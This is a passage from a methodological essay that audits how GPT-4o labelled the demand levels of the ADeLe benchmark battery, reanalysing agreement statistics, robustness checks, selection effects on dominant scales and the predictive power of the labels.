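These studies coded essays, news and political texts, so their error rates may not apply to evaluation tasks, where the coding model may share blind spots with the systems being evaluated. A researcher who reports that systems fail more often on planning tasks than on other tasks should therefore give both the difference in failure rates based on the coding model's labels and the difference after correcting for coding errors, with an interval for the corrected figure. The researcher should also report the coding model's error rates separately for solved and failed tasks.

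## A worked audit: the demand levels of the ADeLe battery

The ADeLe battery comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in 2026. It contains 16,108 exam questions and problems ("items") from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o assigned each item a level from 0 to 5 on each of 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 levels. The researchers use these levels to describe what benchmarks demand, estimate the abilities of AI systems and predict which items a system will solve. They also published enough detail for an outsider to run many of the checks described so far.

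### The rubrics and the prompt

Eleven of the scales cover cognitive demands such as attention, verbal comprehension and logical reasoning. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two describe features that can make an item harder without demanding more skill. "Volume" reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the item, and "atypicality" reflects how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or on the internet. The researchers also calculate a nineteenth feature, "unguessability", from the number of answer choices.

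Each rubric defines the demand, describes six levels and gives three examples of each level, which is far more guidance than most codebooks offer. The researchers also tried to give the levels the same meaning on every scale. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(level − 1) could answer an item at a given level, so about one in 1,000 could answer an item at level 4. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education.

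This makes the scales comparable in principle, but a coder can't tell from an item how many people could solve it. The volume scale would be the easiest to check, because researchers could time people on a sample of items.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports in its Methods that one fixed version of GPT-4o, at temperature zero, coded one scale at a time. The prompt contained the scale's rubric, the item, and instructions to reason step by step and give a whole number from 0 to 5. The prompt template has no place for a solution, a benchmark name or any results, so it avoids several of the problems described earlier. But it names the scale, and only a test with swapped definitions would show whether GPT-4o followed the rubric or the name.

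### Who the panel was

Five of the paper's authors coded 900 items, 50 for each scale. Three of them rated each item independently. They then met to discuss every item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority vote. They call this a Delphi consensus, but a meeting is closer to ordinary adjudication than to a Delphi panel, whose members exchange ratings anonymously.

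The researchers drew the items at random but made sure that each level had at least three. Only GPT-4o's levels were available before the human coding, so the sample contains more items that the model rated very high or very low than a purely random sample would. Unweighted agreement in the sample therefore doesn't describe agreement across the whole battery.

Coding 50 items on one scale usually took 30 to 60 minutes, or about a minute per item. The researchers give several reasons why coders disagreed. Some coders misread terms because English wasn't their main everyday language. Some lacked the knowledge to judge the hardest items, and cultural background affected some knowledge ratings. Coders couldn't explain a few of their ratings afterwards, possibly because they had been tired. The researchers say that people are not the gold standard here.

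### What the agreement scores leave out

The researchers measured agreement with rWG, which can be high even when a coder barely distinguishes one item from another.

| Ratings compared | Mean rWG over 18 scales | Lowest scale |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, before the meeting | 0.83 | 0.70, social-science knowledge |
| GPT-4o and the panel's final levels | 0.86 | 0.75, applied-science knowledge |
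| DeepSeek-V3 and the panel's final levels | 0.83 | 0.67, formal-science knowledge |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B and the panel's final levels | 0.77 | 0.54, formal-science knowledge |

(The supplement prints an average of 0.74 for LLaMA, but its 18 values average 0.77.)

The researchers cite 0.7 as the usual threshold for good agreement. But a coder who is one level off every time would score 0.83, and DeepSeek-V3's average is no better than that. The March 2025 preprint once describes the range for GPT-4o as a Spearman correlation, which would have shown that GPT-4o ranks items much as the panel does. The values are rWG scores, which do not show this.

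GPT-4o's average is slightly higher than the human coders', but only GPT-4o was compared with a consensus, and that kind of comparison inflates a coder's average.

The supplement also includes a confusion matrix for each scale, from which alpha can be calculated. The next table gives interval alpha for seven scales whose counts reproduce the published rWG. The last column is the mean signed difference.

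| Scale | rWG | Exact matches | Alpha | GPT-4o's level minus the panel's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-science knowledge | 0.94 | 66% | 0.96 | +0.10 |
| Critical thinking | 0.91 | 54% | 0.81 | +0.12 |
| Volume | 0.91 | 54% | 0.79 | −0.12 |
| Identifying relevant information | 0.84 | 26% | 0.74 | +0.08 |
| Atypicality | 0.83 | 36% | 0.71 | +0.04 |
| Attention | 0.86 | 40% | 0.64 | +0.20 |
| Verbal comprehension | 0.87 | 44% | 0.62 | +0.10 |

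These results are much more uneven than the rWG scores. Natural-science knowledge would pass all of Krippendorff's thresholds, while attention and verbal comprehension fall below his minimum of 0.667. With only 50 items, each figure is uncertain, and the 95% interval for attention runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.8. Even so, claims about how much attention a benchmark demands have much weaker support than claims about how much natural-science knowledge it demands.

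The two statistics also rank the scales differently. Verbal comprehension scores higher than atypicality on rWG but lower on alpha. The panel put 42 of the 50 comprehension items at level 2 or 3, so a coder could stay close to the panel's ratings without telling the items apart. On natural-science knowledge, the panel put 26 items at level 0 and 17 at level 4, and GPT-4o nearly always distinguished the two groups.

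Reading individual disagreements can suggest why the ratings differ, which neither statistic shows. GPT-4o's weakest scale on rWG is applied-science knowledge, which the rubric illustrates with medicine, law and engineering. The panel put 22 of the scale's 50 items at level 0, but GPT-4o rated 10 of those higher. One of the 10 asks for the results of fertilisation, and GPT-4o put it at level 4. Another item on the scale, about the heat capacity of sulphur dioxide, got level 2 from the panel and level 4 from GPT-4o. Both questions fit better under the natural sciences, so GPT-4o may have correctly recognised that they need specialist knowledge but counted it on the wrong scale. Two examples can't establish this, but if it is right, the remedy would be a clearer boundary between the applied-science and natural-science rubrics, not a better description of level 4.

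### Shuffling the answer choices and changing the model

To test robustness, the researchers shuffled the answer choices in 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o code them again. Agreement between the two codings averaged 0.92 on rWG, which they call near perfect. An average of 0.92 would result if about half of the labels moved by one level and the rest stayed the same, which is a fair amount of movement for a change that shouldn't affect any demand.

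Everyday knowledge scored only 0.74. Moving every label by one level would give 0.83, so some labels must have moved by two or more. In the confusion matrix for this scale, GPT-4o spread 13 items that the panel had placed at a single level across every level from 0 to 5. Researchers should be very cautious about any claim that depends on this scale.

The test varies only the order of the choices, not the rubric's wording, its examples or the model. It doesn't cover open-ended problems. It also never repeats an identical prompt, so it can't separate the effect of the order from the small variation that remains at temperature zero.

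Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 or LLaMA is a better test of whether the labels depend on the coder. The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters little as long as the model is good enough. That holds for the averages, but on formal-science knowledge, rWG with the panel was 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for DeepSeek-V3, and on spatial reasoning it was 0.89 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for DeepSeek-V3. Math-heavy benchmarks could therefore get noticeably different profiles from the two models. The supplement compares each model with the panel but not the models with each other, so we don't know how closely another team's labels would match if it used a different model.

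### When the coder also takes the test

GPT-4o is one of the 15 systems whose abilities the researchers measured, so the same weaknesses could affect both its labels and its answers. The researchers also used it to filter the battery. They had it rate whether each item's recorded answer was accurate, whether the question was objective and whether it was unambiguous, and they dropped every item that got the lowest score on any of these criteria. This removed 16% of the original 21,996 items.

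If GPT-4o misunderstood a question, it could easily judge the correct answer to be wrong, and the filter would remove the item from the test. A researcher checked 50 of the items with the lowest accuracy score and agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and was unsure about the other 62%. The filter probably removed many faulty items, but it may also have removed some sound ones that GPT-4o would have failed. Filtering with a model outside the study would avoid this.

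To find out whether the labels themselves were affected, the researchers correlated GPT-4o's failures with the size of the gap between its level and the panel's. The correlations average −0.06, and the researchers conclude that the two are mostly unrelated. But the average is close to zero partly because positive and negative values cancel. The individual correlations range from −0.35 for attention to +0.38 for applied-science knowledge. With 50 items, a correlation beyond 0.28 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one such value among 18 scales, but there are five.

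The signs of the correlations are also the reverse of what the table's title implies. On the attention scale, GPT-4o solved 18 of the 20 items where its rating matched the panel's, 19 of the 26 where it was one level off, and 1 of the 4 where it was two levels off. Larger gaps went with more failures, so the correlation with failure should be positive, and the published −0.35 is the correlation with success.

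Even with the right sign, these correlations can't reveal whether GPT-4o rated the failed items too high or too low. The confusion matrices can, because they count solved and failed items separately. These are the 26 items that the panel put at level 3 for attention:

| GPT-4o's level | Items GPT-4o solved | Items GPT-4o failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 |

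The panel rated the demand the same in all of them, but GPT-4o's levels average 2.7 for the items it solved and 3.8 for the items it failed. Attention is the most extreme of the seven scales in the earlier table. Across all seven, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.25 levels higher than the panel's for the 106 items it failed and the same as the panel's for the 244 it solved. Chance would not easily produce a difference this large, although there is no sign of it on the verbal comprehension scale.

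If the panel's ratings are taken as correct, this is differential error, which would make the link between demand and failure look stronger than it is. There are at least two possible explanations. GPT-4o may rate an item as demanding because it has trouble solving the item, regardless of the rubric. Or the panel, which spent about a minute on each item, may have missed demands that GPT-4o detected.

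GPT-4o's labels predicted its own results only slightly better than DeepSeek-V3's labels did, with an AUROC of 0.881 compared with 0.876. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen solved item gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The small difference counts against the idea that GPT-4o's labels mainly record its own difficulties, because such labels should predict its failures much better than another model's labels do.

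That is reassuring about GPT-4o coding its own test. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 could still share difficulties and overrate the same confusing items. Experts could rate the items to which the models gave higher levels than the panel did, taking more time and not seeing any labels or results, to distinguish shared difficulties from demands that the panel missed.

### Large gaps on the dominant scale

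The researchers also examined disagreements of two levels or more on each item's "dominant" scale, the one with its highest level. In every such case among the 900 items, GPT-4o had rated the item higher than the panel did, and the researchers took this as a sign of good annotation.

Choosing the dominant scale would produce much of this apparent upward bias even if GPT-4o had no bias. Suppose an item demands level 3 on all 18 scales. GPT-4o rates each scale one level too high 10% of the time and one level too low 10% of the time, and its errors on different scales are independent. On 85% of such items it will overrate at least one scale, which then becomes the dominant one. An underrated scale will almost never be dominant, so large downward gaps would be rare on dominant scales.

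Including every coded item, dominant or not, avoids this selection. On the seven scales in the earlier table, GPT-4o was at least two levels above the panel on 14 items and at least two levels below it on 4. The sampling raised both counts, because the researchers drew extra items from the ends of GPT-4o's range. GPT-4o had put all 4 of the items with large downward gaps at level 0, and 6 of the 14 with large upward gaps at level 5. The mean signed difference across the seven scales is only +0.07 levels. Selection probably explains most of the pattern on the dominant scales, though a slight upward bias may also contribute.

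The researchers also misinterpret the individual cases. They say that when GPT-4o solved one of these items, the result favoured its rating over the panel's, because GPT-4o had rated the item easier. By their own definition, GPT-4o had rated it harder. A correct answer to the fertilisation question, for instance, fits the panel's level 0 better than GPT-4o's level 4.

The selection also affects the ability scores. For each scale, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence) plots a system's success rate against the demand level, using only items on which that scale is dominant. The system's ability is the demand level at which a fitted curve crosses 50% success. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for natural-science knowledge, based on 3,785 of the 16,108 items.

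Items that GPT-4o overrated are more likely to enter such a curve, particularly near the top. GPT-4o put 25 items at level 5 on the seven scales, and the panel put only 3 of them there. Suppose a system solves 60% of true level 4 items and 30% of true level 5 items. If half of the items labelled 5 belong at level 4, the system will solve 45% of the items with that label. The curve will then fall to 50% at a higher demand level, and the system will look more able than it is.

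The size of this effect in the real battery is unknown, because the panel coded each item on a single scale. Having people code a few hundred items on all 18 scales would show how often they choose the same dominant scale as GPT-4o and how much the ability scores would change.

### Does successful prediction support the labels?

Since no true levels exist, the researchers argue that evidence for a rubric can come from whether its labels predict success on items a system hasn't yet attempted, as well as from agreement with people. To test the labels' predictive power, they trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict each system's results from the 18 levels and unguessability. They compared these inputs with several simpler ones, including GPT-4o's rating of each item's difficulty from 1 to 5.

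The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 systems, weighted toward the more accurate ones. "New tasks" and "new benchmarks" are those with no items in the random forest's training data.

| Labels used for prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 scales coded by GPT-4o | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 18 scales coded by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
| 18 scales coded by LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |
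| One difficulty rating by GPT-4o | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, reports that the method predicts performance with about 88% accuracy. The figure matches the AUROC of 0.881 for GPT-4o, but AUROC isn't the share of predictions that were right. Someone who predicted that GPT-4o would solve every item would be right 71% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

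These results support the labels. Random labels could not predict success, and the 18 scales contain information that a single difficulty rating lacks. The advantage doesn't come mainly from the number of answer choices, because AUROC on familiar tasks was still 0.827 without unguessability, volume and atypicality.

The advantage is much smaller on new benchmarks, at 0.05 instead of 0.11. A likely reason is that the pattern of 18 levels can indicate which benchmark an item comes from, and so how often systems solve items like it, which helps the random forest less when the benchmark is new. For o1, the most accurate system tested, DeepSeek-V3's 18 levels reached 0.673 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's single difficulty rating reached 0.672.

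But accurate prediction doesn't show that each scale measures what its name suggests. If someone swapped the names "logical reasoning" and "social cognition" throughout the data, statements about which benchmarks require logical reasoning would be wrong, but every AUROC in the table would stay the same because a random forest doesn't use the names.

Accurate prediction also doesn't rule out some kinds of bias. A decision tree splits items only by whether a level is above or below some cutoff, so if a model rated every item one level too high, the tree's cutoffs would be one level higher and its predictions would be equally good. But the ability scores would all be one level too high.

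LLaMA's labels predicted success on familiar tasks nearly as well overall as GPT-4o's, even though its rWG with the panel on formal-science knowledge was only 0.54, far below GPT-4o's 0.81. Labels that separate hard items from easy ones may therefore not be good enough to explain what makes the items hard.

The scales also overlap. When the researchers added features in order of importance, prediction stopped improving after about eight, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. Merging related scales into 11 broad ones lowered AUROC on familiar tasks only from 0.838 to 0.825. The scale for abstraction and learning has a correlation above 0.8 with two others. Successful prediction therefore gives little support to each of the 18 scales separately, though this doesn't prove that they measure the same thing, since the demands may really occur together in exam questions.

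This matters little for choosing which AI system to send a question to, because that requires only accurate prediction, whatever the scales are called. It matters more when the researchers use the scales' names to explain results. For example, a DeepSeek model solved 61.8% of the easier half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% of the harder half. The researchers attribute the drop to higher reasoning demands, because GPT-4o gave the harder half higher levels for logical and quantitative reasoning. If those scales partly record general difficulty, this explanation adds little to the fact that the problems are harder.

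A more direct test would change one demand at a time, for example by adding a dependent step to a logic problem while keeping the topic, vocabulary and length the same. The level for logical reasoning should then rise, while the levels for knowledge and comprehension should not change. The ADeLe researchers considered generating such problems to calibrate their scales but decided against it because the resulting scales would not have been comparable with each other. That objection doesn't apply to using the problems to check the existing labels.
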